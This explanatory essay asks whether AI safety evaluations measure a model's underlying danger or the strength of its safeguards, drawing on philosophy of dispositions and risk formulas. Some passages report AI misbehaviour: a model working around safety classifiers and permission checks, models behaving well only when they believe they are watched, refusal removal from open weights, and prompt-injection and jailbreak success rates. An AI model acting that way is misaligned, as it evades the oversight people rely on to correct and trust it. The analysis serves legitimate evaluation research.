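# Do AI safety evaluations measure the strength of safeguards or the underlying danger?

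## What is tested when an AI system is tested for safety

An AI safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI system can do, how prone it is to do harm, or how well its protections hold. AI companies run evaluations before and after they release a model, and government institutes and independent testers run others. The results influence who may use a system and under what restrictions. A model may get a good result because it is harmless in the respect tested or because something stopped it from doing harm, and the score often looks the same either way. The difference matters if a protection fails or someone steals a copy of the model without its protections.

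The American AI company Anthropic currently sells one model in two forms that differ in their safeguards. Its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all of the company's users. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos through a verification programme. Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), attributes the whole difference to the more permissive safeguards in Mythos.

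Suppose a tester sends both forms of the model the same hundred requests for help breaking into computer networks. Fable's filters would catch most of them, while Mythos, used by a customer cleared for security work, would help with many more. The tester would get two different scores for the same model, and the lower score would not be evidence that the model is bad at hacking.

Something similar happened with the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that pair (a system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model) explains that Fable's filters fired consistently across the hacking tests and that, on most interfaces, Fable passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable's hacking performance was therefore nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic left out Fable's results and reported those of Mythos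 with safeguards off. Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026. The graph of hacking tests in its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* comes from a mode in which Fable blocks flagged requests without passing them to another model, and Fable made no progress in that mode. The same weights can therefore produce a score of zero, the score of Opus 4.8 or the score of Mythos, depending on the safeguards around them.

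### The parts of a deployed system

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, and a safety test may examine either. The model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and turn an input into an output. The system, which is what users interact with, also includes the standing instructions that precede each conversation (the system prompt), the software that lets the model work in steps and use tools, and any databases it draws on.

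Developers train a model to decline harmful requests. This protection is stored in the model's weights, so it is copied along with them. It is debatable whether trained refusal is part of the model or one of its safeguards. For testing, developers also make a helpful-only version, which they train to comply with every request.

Classifiers are AI programs, separate from the model's weights, that check what a user sends or what the model produces for signs of misuse. Fable 5.1 checks for hacking in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by looking at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while working on a request. Anything that looks related to hacking goes to a second AI model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Most conversations are unaffected. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions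 involved no hand-over to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. For practical purposes, a user who asks about computer intrusion is talking to a different system from one who asks about spreadsheets, even though both systems have the same name.

Classifiers also catch harmless work, which can affect scores on tests unrelated to safety. The blogger paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the safeguards against hacking interfered with tasks that involved no hacking.

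Monitors watch what a system does and report it, sometimes only after the event. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps a model's actions away from real files and networks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates monitoring after the event from what it calls blocking interventions, which include sandboxes, blocking classifiers, reviews of code changes and the security of the model's weights. Such monitoring cannot undo harm that has already happened, but it can help staff close an account or repair a filter. Anthropic supports it by keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can look for attacks that stretch over many requests.

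Access rules determine who may use which form of a system, and through what product. A system can have more than two forms. In June, for example, Anthropic planned to give some biologists Fable 5 without its biology safeguards but with its hacking safeguards on. Large business customers without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can benefit from it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities.

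### Capability, disposition and risk

The literature uses several overlapping vocabularies for these matters. The main terms have the following meanings here:

- Capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try.
- Disposition is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. Many authors call it "propensity".
- A safeguard is anything that a developer adds to prevent, block or detect harm, such as refusal training, a classifier, a monitor, a sandbox or a limit on access.
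- A configuration is the exact thing under test: which weights, with which safeguards running, with which tools and permissions, and for which users.
- Underlying danger is the harm a model could do, or would tend to do, with a stated set of safeguards absent. It combines capability and disposition.

An AI system can be capable of something it is not disposed to do. Grey and Segerie imagine a system that can write malicious code on request but never does so unprompted. Its programming skill and its restraint would need separate tests, because neither can be inferred from the other.

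The definition of underlying danger requires a *stated* set of safeguards because "without safeguards" can mean several things. The system card for the 5.1 pair describes Mythos in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having more permissive ones. It also reports that Mythos refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so Mythos evidently still had the trained refusals that only the helpful-only version lacks.

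Risk also depends on factors outside the model, namely how many people attempt harm, how often they succeed and how much damage follows. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harmful outcome multiplied by its damage, summed over all such outcomes. Risk managers estimate expected harm both without controls, which they call inherent or unmitigated risk, and with controls in place, which they call residual risk. The difference between the two estimates is the amount by which the controls reduce expected harm.

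A seat belt reduces the injury a driver can expect from a crash but does not change the car's speed. The inherent risk is the risk of driving at that speed without a belt, and the residual risk is the risk that remains with one. If a crash-test dummy is undamaged, the engineers learn that this belt was good enough at this speed, but not how fast the car can go or what would happen to an unbelted driver.

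Safety evaluations measure both kinds of risk indirectly. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, stresses that evaluators work with proxies. They cannot stage a biological attack to see whether a chatbot helps, so they test, for example, whether it gives accurate laboratory information or shortens the time a person needs to plan one.

### The main kinds of evaluation

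The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sorts pre-release evaluations by objective into three kinds: maximal capability evaluations, safeguard evaluations and uplift studies. The Forum, an industry body, drew this taxonomy from published work and from experts among its members. The brief has no category for tests of disposition, and it does not cover the monitoring of live use because it deals only with tests before release. Both have since become an important part of what developers report, so a usable list needs to include them, which brings the total to five.

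Capability tests are meant to find the upper limit of what a model can do, typically before the developer adds safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, testers may use every available tool, including further training and extra software around the model. Drawing out a model's full performance in this way is called elicitation. The Forum adds that a test should assume a specific kind of attacker, such as one who has stolen the weights but has little computing power for retraining them, rather than one with unlimited resources. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Anthropic ran it on Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off. In half of the runs, the test software used a very simple form of elicitation, prompting the model to keep trying whenever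 it stopped early.

Safeguard tests take place with the protections on, and the Forum advises repeating them whenever the developer retrains the model, changes a protection or adds a tool. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Participants spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none.

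Grey and Segerie describe the control evaluation, which is similar to a safeguard test but treats the model itself, rather than a user, as the adversary. It tests whether monitors and barriers would hold if the model worked against them. A reassuring result can mean that the barriers are solid, that the monitors catch every attempt, or that the model lacks the skill to get past them. Grey and Segerie contrast a model that "can't yet do it" with one that "tries and fails". The distinction affects how long the reassurance will last, because the next model may have the missing skill.

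Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, can test either the underlying danger or the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum writes that it can bring out a model's harmful capabilities and measure residual risk, while CSET presents it mainly as a way of trying to break existing guardrails. Readers therefore can't tell from the statement "we red-teamed the model" which of these the team measured.

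Tests of disposition measure what a model does when it has a choice. Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, for example, scores a model for deception, cooperation with users who want to misuse it, and other unwanted behavior. In June, Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 and stated that Fable 5 would score similarly because the underlying model is the same. That inference is fair for a tendency to deceive but weaker for cooperation with misuse, because Fable's classifiers redirect some of those conversations to Opus 4.8, which has its own dispositions.

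Capability can also affect the results of a test of disposition. A model gives true answers only if it knows the truth and is inclined to tell it, so a rise in measured truthfulness may mean only that the model knows more, as Grey and Segerie observe.

Studies of people using a system test whether access to it changes what they can accomplish. In the standard design, an uplift study, one group works with the AI and a control group works with other resources, such as web search. The system card for the 5.2 pair, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes a looser test in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific scenarios. In one scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. That is the users' own estimate, and a control group would have provided firmer evidence. Even with a control group, the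 results depend heavily on who takes part. In one study of planning biological attacks, cited by CSET, participants' expertise affected their success more than access to a language model did.

Monitoring of live use measures how often a system does certain things while people are using it. For example, monitors on Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1 detected the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions they covered. Such a rate depends on what the monitors can detect and what staff ask for, as well as on the model.

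### Two changes to imagine

To tell what any of these results measures, one can ask whether the number would change if only the safeguards changed, and whether it would change if only the model changed. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the tasks, the users and the elicitation effort.

| Changes with the safeguards alone | Changes with the model alone | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
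| No | Yes | The underlying danger |
| Yes | No | The safeguards |
| Yes | Yes | A mixture of the two |
| No | No | Neither |

The ExploitBench result for Mythos 5.1 belongs in the top row. The classifiers were off, so better ones would not have changed the score, but a more skilled model would have raised it. Fable 5.1's performance on the same kind of task belongs in the row below. If Anthropic had put a far more skilled model behind the same filters, and the filters had kept triggering, the score would still have reflected Opus 4.8's ability. Results from attacks on Fable can mislead in a similar way. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

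Tests with plainly harmful requests tend to produce scores that depend on both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models did, but that it handled them better on the company's own website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. A test belongs in the bottom row when it has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. Anthropic declined to draw a conclusion from its test of automated influence campaigns partly because scores seemed to have reached their ceiling.

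It is much easier to change the safeguards alone than to change the model alone. Fable and Mythos share their weights, so any difference between their scores on the same test, beyond chance, comes from what surrounds the model. Testing the effect of the model alone requires two models with identical safeguards, which developers seldom offer because they usually revise both at once. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 are close to such a pair. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, but also adjusted them to stop fewer harmless requests and to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. A difference between the two releases' scores could therefore come from the new model, the new safeguard settings, or both.

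## Where a model's own danger ends and its safeguards begin

To change only the safeguards, or only the model, a tester must first decide which parts of a system count as safeguards. A filter that runs as a separate program is easy to classify, but a refusal that the developer trained into the weights or a gap that the developer left in the training data is harder. Philosophers face a similar problem when they disagree about whether a glass is still fragile if something would stop it from breaking. Their distinctions apply quite well to AI systems and help most with disposition, which is harder to measure than capability.

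### One curve for ability, another for tendency

Researchers usually assume that more capability never makes a model worse at a task. Exam designers make the same assumption in item response theory, a family of statistical methods that puts test-takers' ability and question difficulty on a single scale. The probability of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal and rises along an S-shaped curve towards 100% as ability grows.

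A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. An investor, for instance, can lose money through recklessness or through excessive caution. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore gave each test question an "ideal band", the range of a tendency within which a model is likely to answer well. Their formula multiplies two S-shaped curves. One rises as the tendency passes the lower limit of the band, and the other falls as it passes the upper limit:

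probability of success = A × S(a(θ − lower limit)) × S(a(upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, S is the S-shaped curve and a sets how steep it is. The factor A scales the result so that the probability is exactly 1 in the middle of the band. The researchers also make the curves steeper for narrow bands, which keeps the probability at about one half at either limit. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for capability, a special case in which no amount is too much.

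One test item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payouts are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. On a scale where positive numbers mean aversion to risk, the band for choosing that option runs from −3 to 1. A model far below −3 is reckless enough to choose the $500 gamble, and a model far above 1 takes the certain $10, though either may be able to calculate the averages. Without any instructions about risk, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 and a small DeepSeek-R1 variant scored 1.10. By the formula, both would choose the best option only about half the time or slightly more often, with Llama erring towards the $500 gamble and the DeepSeek variant towards the certain $10.

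Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used easy multiple-choice questions so that ability would not affect the scores. They used about 250 for each of four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge). They then checked whether information about these tendencies helped to predict a model's success on other tasks. On a set of questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, it usually improved predictions by 0.02 or 0.03, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On six existing benchmarks, such as law-school and civil-service exams, the average gain was 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark and close to zero when it had. These gains are small, but exams give tendencies little chance to affect results, and the researchers expect them to matter more in long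 tasks and in interactions with people or other AI systems.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, an October follow-up by Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), extends the method to 28 tendencies, including need for power, conformity and Machiavellianism. Its 8,376 items draw on settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. Each item has one option that serves the stated objective, one that expresses the tendency, and one that is wrong for an unrelated reason. GPT-4o wrote the items, and GPT-5.1 then judged the suitable band for each without seeing the intended one. GPT-5.1's band matched the intended band exactly on 30.5% of the items, and was within one level at both ends on 83.2%. One level is a sizeable disagreement on a seven-level scale. The check also covers only the items, and the battery's value will depend on how well its scores predict the behaviour of real systems.

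Both papers measure success at a task, while safety evaluators are interested in harm. A manipulative model may do its task very well and still cause harm. A tendency to deceive users needs no lower limit, since less is always better. Refusal fits the two-sided curve more naturally, because a model can refuse too little and help attackers, or refuse too much and be useless to a nurse who asks about overdoses.

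Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that existing tests of tendencies often confuse them with capability or with refusal mechanisms. Their easy questions address the confusion with capability but not the confusion with refusal mechanisms, because a released model's score reflects whatever its developer trained into it, including any training meant as a safeguard.

### Anthropic's definition of misalignment

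Disposition can also be defined by what happens inside the model, rather than by its choices in a test. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 defines misalignment this way, as "a latent property of a specific computation". Mowshowitz quotes the definition in full in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Under this definition, a computation is misaligned if it influences the model's output, or plausibly could, and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

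Under this definition, a model can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it and all its outputs look harmless. For example, scheming counts even if it happens within a single pass through the model's network, the step that produces one fragment of text. Honest mistakes and lack of skill don't count, although they can also do harm.

A computation is an event, whereas a disposition is a lasting trait that may never show. Anthropic also accounts for dispositions by distinguishing pervasive from context-dependent misalignment. Pervasive misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment occurs only under conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly miss them.

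The report then breaks each risk into three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nothing prevents. This separates the safeguards, which the third factor describes, from the model and its circumstances. Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity, true by definition but useful only to someone who can measure the factors.

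### The packed glass

Philosophers use "disposition" for properties such as fragility and solubility, which objects have even when they aren't showing them. Under the obvious definition, called the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if and only if it would do it in those conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. A tester relies on the same idea when they send a model a harmful request and infer its tendencies from the answer.

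C. B. Martin published a well-known objection to the simple analysis in 1994. He imagined a dead electrical wire connected to a device, the electro-fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes the wire live. The wire would conduct electricity if touched, so under the simple analysis it wrongly counts as live. The device can also work in reverse and cut off a live wire at the moment of contact. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis describes a finkish disposition as one that "would straight away vanish if put to the test". He adds that the reverse device could be as ordinary as a fast circuit breaker.

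Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird raised a different objection. A glass in protective packing seems fragile, yet it wouldn't break if struck. Johnston called the packing a masker, and Bird called such things antidotes, because an antidote can stop a poison from acting without making it any less poisonous. Unlike a fink, which changes the object itself, a masker leaves the object as it was and interrupts the process that leads to the result.

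There are also mimics, which produce the result without the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man within earshot hates styrofoam and would tear the dish apart if he heard that sound. The dish would break if struck, but only because of him.

Lewis relied on the principle that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. In his best-known example, a sorcerer watches over one glass from a production line and plans to make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass is identical to the others, which are fragile, so by this principle it is fragile too. Fable and Mythos are like two glasses from that line, so if Lewis is right, the stronger classifiers around Fable don't change what the model inside it is disposed to do.

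Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis. They argue that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Both claims fit the analysis, since the glass would not break if struck in its packing but would break if struck without it. The packed glass seems to be a counterexample because people use the word "fragile" without saying whether the packing is there. People arguing about whether a model is dangerous often leave out the conditions in the same way.

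David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that an object has a disposition if it would show that disposition in a suitable proportion of the relevant situations. This account allows for degrees, so one glass can be more fragile than another, and it suits AI models, which may answer the same request differently from one run to the next. But it is difficult to decide which situations count and how much weight each should get. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues similarly criticise ordinary propensity scores because a single score depends on the mix of situations in the benchmark.

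### Can the packing be part of the glass?

In all these examples the protection comes from outside the object, whereas a refusal trained into a model's weights is part of the model. Philosophers disagree about whether an object can mask its own disposition.

In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, Choi describes a glass that has the same delicate microstructure as a fragile one, but also an internal property that would remove that microstructure if something struck the glass. He thinks this glass isn't fragile. People judge whether an object is fragile by imagining it struck in standard conditions, which concern only its surroundings, and this glass would survive with nothing around to protect it. He contrasts it with a triangle that would turn into a rectangle if anyone began to count its corners. It is still a triangle until then, because shape, unlike fragility, doesn't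 depend on how an object would respond.

Randolph Clarke rejects this conclusion. Someone may have the same muscles as clearly strong people but be unable to lift heavy things because of some other internal fact, and it would still be reasonable to call that person strong. Internal finks also have the same causal effect as external ones. If an external device can block a disposition without showing that the disposition was never there, an internal device should be able to as well.

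Lauren Ashwell gives the example of a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it safely while the skin is intact, and peeling it exposes the poison without adding any. Johansen (2025), in *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution*, also defends such internal masks and develops a theory of dispositions that allows for them.

Toby Handfield and Bird suspect that such examples confuse a part with the whole. On their view, the uranium in a reactor is disposed to melt down without the safety rods, but the complete reactor has no disposition to melt down. Ashwell replies with the example of a sour fruit that contains a protein which makes it taste sweet. The fruit need not have a protein-free part that is sour, and removing the protein might change the fruit in other ways.

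Refusal training adjusts weights that also serve other functions, so a developer can't remove a model's refusals as if they were a separate part. A helpful-only version is trained differently, so it may differ from the released model in more than its willingness to help.

### Four classes of safeguard

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) sort safeguards into four classes. Because they were interested in open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, they asked how much control over the model's surroundings each class requires. The table adds the nearest counterpart to each class from the glass examples. Annealing is a heat treatment that Lewis mentions as a way to make a glass joint less fragile.

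| What the safeguard does | Example | Counterpart with the glass | Can the developer rely on it once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits capability | Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data | Annealing the glass | Partly, since users can train the model further |
| Aligns behaviour | Training the model to refuse | A protective property inside the glass | Partly, since users can alter the weights |
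| Controls inputs and outputs | A classifier that blocks harmful answers | Packing material | No, since users can run the model without it |
| Restricts access | Approving customers individually | A locked cupboard | No |

Dombrowski and colleagues also ask whether a safeguard mitigates a dangerous capability or only suppresses it. Access rules and classifiers can at most suppress it, because they don't change the model. Refusal training changes the model but usually leaves its knowledge in place. Only a limit on capability is meant to reduce what the model could do whoever uses it, and even that can fail if someone teaches the model what it lacks.

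### Five cases

An output classifier is the clearest example of a safeguard that masks a model's danger, because it doesn't change the weights. Someone worried about theft will ignore the classifier when estimating the model's danger, because a thief could copy the model without it. Someone responsible for the hosted service may answer that customers never use the model without the classifier, and that a harm nobody can cause through the service isn't a danger of the service. The first person is judging the model and the second is judging the service, and they would stop disagreeing if each said which one they meant.

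When Fable hands a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, the dangerous request itself causes a weaker model to take over. The system as a whole is therefore closer to the fink that works like a circuit breaker than to packing.

People disagree more deeply about trained refusal. A follower of Choi can argue that a model which declines to explain how to make a nerve agent is not disposed to explain it. On this view, the refusal came from training, but so did the model's grammar, and there is no "real" model underneath that training left untouched. A follower of Ashwell can answer that the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and that the developer added the refusal as a protection, which people with the weights can remove. Dombrowski and colleagues removed it from versions of Llama and Qwen, and those models then helped with dangerous requests far more often.

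The two sides agree about capability, because refusing a request doesn't remove a model's ability to fulfill it. They disagree about disposition. It makes sense to treat refusal as a safeguard and turn it off when testing capability, since refusals would hide what the model can do. A test of how the released model behaves toward its users should leave refusal on, because those users will never have access to the model without it.

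Keeping dangerous texts out of the training data changes the model itself. Some people would say this lowers the underlying danger, because a model that never learned how to enhance a virus cannot reveal the method, even to someone who steals the model. Others would call the gap a safeguard, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, because somebody could fill it with further training, or perhaps just with a search engine. The toolkit paper cites work in which dangerous knowledge came back after developers had tried to make a model unlearn it. That is good evidence about unlearning, but weaker evidence about knowledge that a model never had.

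The effort needed to fill a gap in a model's knowledge seems the best guide to whether the gap is a safeguard or a real lack of capability. If filling it takes as much data and expertise as teaching the subject to any comparable model, the model really lacks the capability. If a small amount of extra training is enough, the gap was acting as a safeguard, much as a refusal does.

A system prompt lies outside the weights, and developers who let customers write their own can't rely on it for protection, so one evaluator will treat it as a safeguard and test the model without it. Experiments give this view some support. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push each model towards one extreme of a tendency or the other, and in most cases the measured tendency closely matched the instruction, with correlations of 0.9 or more. A model that gambles because of its prompt is like the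 styrofoam dish, which breaks only because of the man nearby.

Another evaluator will object that following instructions is itself one of the model's dispositions, and an important one for safety. Models differ in how well they do it, and GPT-4o, for example, followed instructions about risk closely (a correlation of 0.94) but instructions about introversion much less so (0.60). An empty prompt is also just one more context, which few customers may use, so it doesn't reveal the model's true character. Both evaluators have a point, so a disposition score needs to come with the prompt that produced it. Testing a range of prompts is better where possible, because it also shows how easily an instruction can change the model's behavior.

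The fifth model behaves well because it thinks it is being watched. This case has practical relevance because Anthropic warns that a model may act differently when it recognises an evaluation. One reasonable view is that the belief works as a safeguard and the model itself is dangerous, just as a driver who slows down only for speed cameras is still a fast driver. The opposite view is that behaving well under observation is a real disposition of the model. If the developer monitors all of its use, and the model knows this, the harmful behaviour may never occur.

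The first view is more cautious because, as the philosophy of finks explains, repeating a test will not reveal a harmful tendency that the test itself makes disappear. Testers can switch off other safeguards, but here they have to change what the model believes, and they can't easily confirm that they succeeded. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's category of context-dependent misalignment, which is that the narrow context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. The misalignment would then be active in ordinary use and absent from the tests. Anthropic's definition can still count such a model as misaligned while it is behaving well, because a computation that amounts to waiting until nobody is looking is plainly objectionable and affects the output even when the output is harmless.

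### Choosing a baseline

In most of these cases the answer depended on who might cause the harm and what that person could remove. Underlying danger therefore has no value until someone states a baseline, meaning which safeguards to take as absent and who could remove them. A single set of weights has several baselines:

| Possible source of harm | Safeguards to take as absent | Safeguards that may still help |
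|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer | Only those the customer can get past | All four classes |
| An approved customer | Filters and access limits that the developer has lifted | Trained refusal, gaps in the training data, monitoring |
| A thief with little computing power | Access rules, classifiers, monitors and the system prompt | Trained refusal, gaps in the training data |
| A skilled user of public weights | The same ones, and trained refusal | Gaps in the training data, while they are costly to fill |
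| The model acting against its developer | The model's own trained restraint | Sandboxes, monitors, limits on its permissions |

The rows are simplified. A thief with little computing power might download someone else's tool for removing refusals, and would then belong in the row below. The purpose of naming a source of harm is to make such questions explicit.

A developer can get fairly close to measuring a model's capability without safeguards by using a helpful-only version and thorough elicitation. For disposition, there is no natural point at which to stop removing training. A helpful-only model has been trained to comply, and that tendency is no more original to it than the tendency to refuse is to the released model. A model fresh from its first stage of training, before anyone has taught it to act as an assistant, mostly continues whatever text it is given and has few of the tendencies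 that evaluators ask about. Testers therefore can't avoid choosing what counts as a safeguard by removing all training in how to behave and measuring the disposition that remains.

Risk managers have had the same difficulty defining inherent risk. Many define it as the risk with no controls. Others object that this state is purely hypothetical, since any real bank, for example, has some locks, passwords or staff rules. They define inherent risk as the risk under existing controls, which may be incomplete, and then ask how much additional controls would reduce it.

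Suppose two AI developers have identical models, each with trained refusals and a classifier, and both are considering adding a new monitor. One estimates inherent risk with all safeguards switched off, and the other estimates it with the refusals and classifier running. Both call the result "inherent risk", but the second developer's figure will be lower, so a regulator comparing the two could easily conclude that the second developer's model is less dangerous.

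## Why one failure rate cannot measure both

Once a tester has stated a baseline, a short formula connects the model's own behaviour to the failure rate of the protected system:

r = p × f

Here r is the observed rate of harm, p is the rate at which the model would do the harmful thing without external safeguards, and f is the share of those attempts that the safeguards let through. External safeguards are those outside the weights, so trained refusals still operate when p is measured, and they lower it. A tester worried about stolen weights could instead count refusals as safeguards, which would raise p, lower f and leave r unchanged.

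A test of a protected system usually reports only the overall failure rate, r, which doesn't show how often the model attempts harm or how often those attempts get through. For example, r would be 1% for both Model A, which attempts harm in 50% of test cases and gets 2% of those attempts through, and Model B, which attempts harm in 2% of cases and gets 50% of those attempts through.

| In 1,000 test cases | Model A | Model B |
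|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts (p) | 500 (50%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of attempts let through (f) | 2% | 50% |
| Harmful outcomes (r) | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| r if f rises by 10 percentage points | 6% | 1.2% |
| r if the safeguards fail completely | 50% | 2% |

Model A depends on its safeguards far more than Model B does. If the safeguards failed completely, A's rate of harm would be 50 times as high, while B's would only double. Even a modest deterioration would affect A much more.

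The score does set a lower limit on p. Because f cannot exceed 100%, p must be at least r, so a score of 1% means that p is between 1% and 100%. A high failure rate is therefore evidence that the model is dangerous, but a low one is not evidence that it is harmless. A score of zero can mean that the model made no attempts, in which case the test did not measure the safeguards.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports how often two other models, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, failed against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model, but without them 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5.

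The zero for Mythos 5 is stronger evidence about its safeguards than the zero for Sonnet 5. There were 1,290 attempts on each model, so about 383 succeeded against the unprotected Mythos 5 and 12 against the unprotected Sonnet 5. If similar numbers would have succeeded in the protected runs without the safeguards, then the safeguards around Mythos 5 let through less than 1% of them, with 95% confidence. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation shows only that the safeguards let through less than about 22%. Both limits are somewhat too low because the calculation treats repeated attempts in the same test environment as independent.

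Even a direct measurement of p combines capability with disposition. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, examines the moments when the next action decides whether harm occurs. An agent may then take the safe action, take the unsafe one, or fail to do anything useful. An agent that often fails will have a low p even if it never chooses the safe action.

### Measuring the two separately

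The most direct way to separate p from f is to repeat the test with the external safeguards off. This gives p, and dividing r by p gives f. Everything else has to stay the same, including the tasks, tools and attackers' effort, and the model must not behave differently because the safeguards are off.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested LLM agents in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version of the software blocked forbidden transfers and counted them, while the other recorded them but let them go ahead. On tasks that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed them in 41% of cases in the permissive version. The researchers conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions.

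The figures don't support that conclusion. The permissive version, which produced the 41%, had no enforcement, so dividing 41 by 82 doesn't give f. The gap may exist because the model behaved differently in the two versions, or because the two counts measured different things. But Yu and her colleagues are right that a blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and that a test that records only completed harm will miss that evidence.

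The other way is to test the safeguards on known attempts. This gives f, and dividing r by f gives p. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) describes such a test for AI systems that act in the physical world. It tests each guardrail on the same agent with a set of unsafe instructions. It reports both the share that get past the guardrail and the share that end in a hazardous action. The second share is typically lower because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction. The test also includes safe instructions, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have an f of zero but be useless.

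Known attempts must reach the safeguard in the form it would meet in real use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put a text classifier in front of two open-weight models and sent them disguised harmful requests. The classifier blocked 28 to 30% of the requests when it received them as the attacker sent them, and 98% when it received the plain requests behind the disguises. Published research uses both procedures, although no classifier in real use could receive the plain request. An evaluator who followed the second procedure would estimate that the classifier missed 2% of attacks, when it actually missed about 70%.

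A count of blocked requests doesn't show how much harm the classifier prevented, because the model might have refused many of those requests anyway. The overall refusal rate doesn't show the classifier's contribution either. Zhang and colleagues tested two classifiers in front of the same model. The system with the first classifier refused all 100 harmful requests, 99 of which the classifier blocked. The system with the second refused 91, but its classifier blocked none of them and the model refused them all. Testers can count classifier blocks and model refusals separately without extra work, because a classifier's block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message that they can recognise.

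A tester who can't switch the safeguards off can still compare models behind the same ones. If f is the same for two models, the ratio of their failure rates equals the ratio of their p values, though the values remain unknown. However, the same safeguards often have a different f for different models. *ActBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, varied the model and the surrounding software separately. The choice of model made the larger difference to safety, and attacks still succeeded often in all six software setups. *ActBench* calls for further controlled runs before anyone attributes average gains to particular components.

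### Why f depends on the model

Suppose a filter stops every easy attempt but no hard ones. If a model makes 99 easy attempts and 1 hard one, the filter lets through 1%. If another model makes 90 easy attempts and 10 hard ones, the same filter lets through 10%, so the failure rate is ten times as high.

A new model can therefore attempt harm less often than the old one and still cause more of it. If the old model attempts harm in 10% of cases and 1% of its attempts are too hard for the safeguards to stop, it causes harm in 0.1% of cases. If the new model attempts harm in only 2% of cases but 10% of its attempts are too hard to stop, it causes harm in 0.2%.

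Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, observed this effect while training small language models to be safer. A safety classifier scored each model's answers during training, and the model learned to produce answers that scored well. A separate classifier, which did not affect training, counted the harmful answers. The table compares the first 50 training steps with the second half of training in two of their runs on Llama 3.1. In the table, f is the share of harmful answers that the training classifier confidently passed as safe.

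| Source of the training score | Harmful answers (p) | Share passed (f) | Harmful and passed (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
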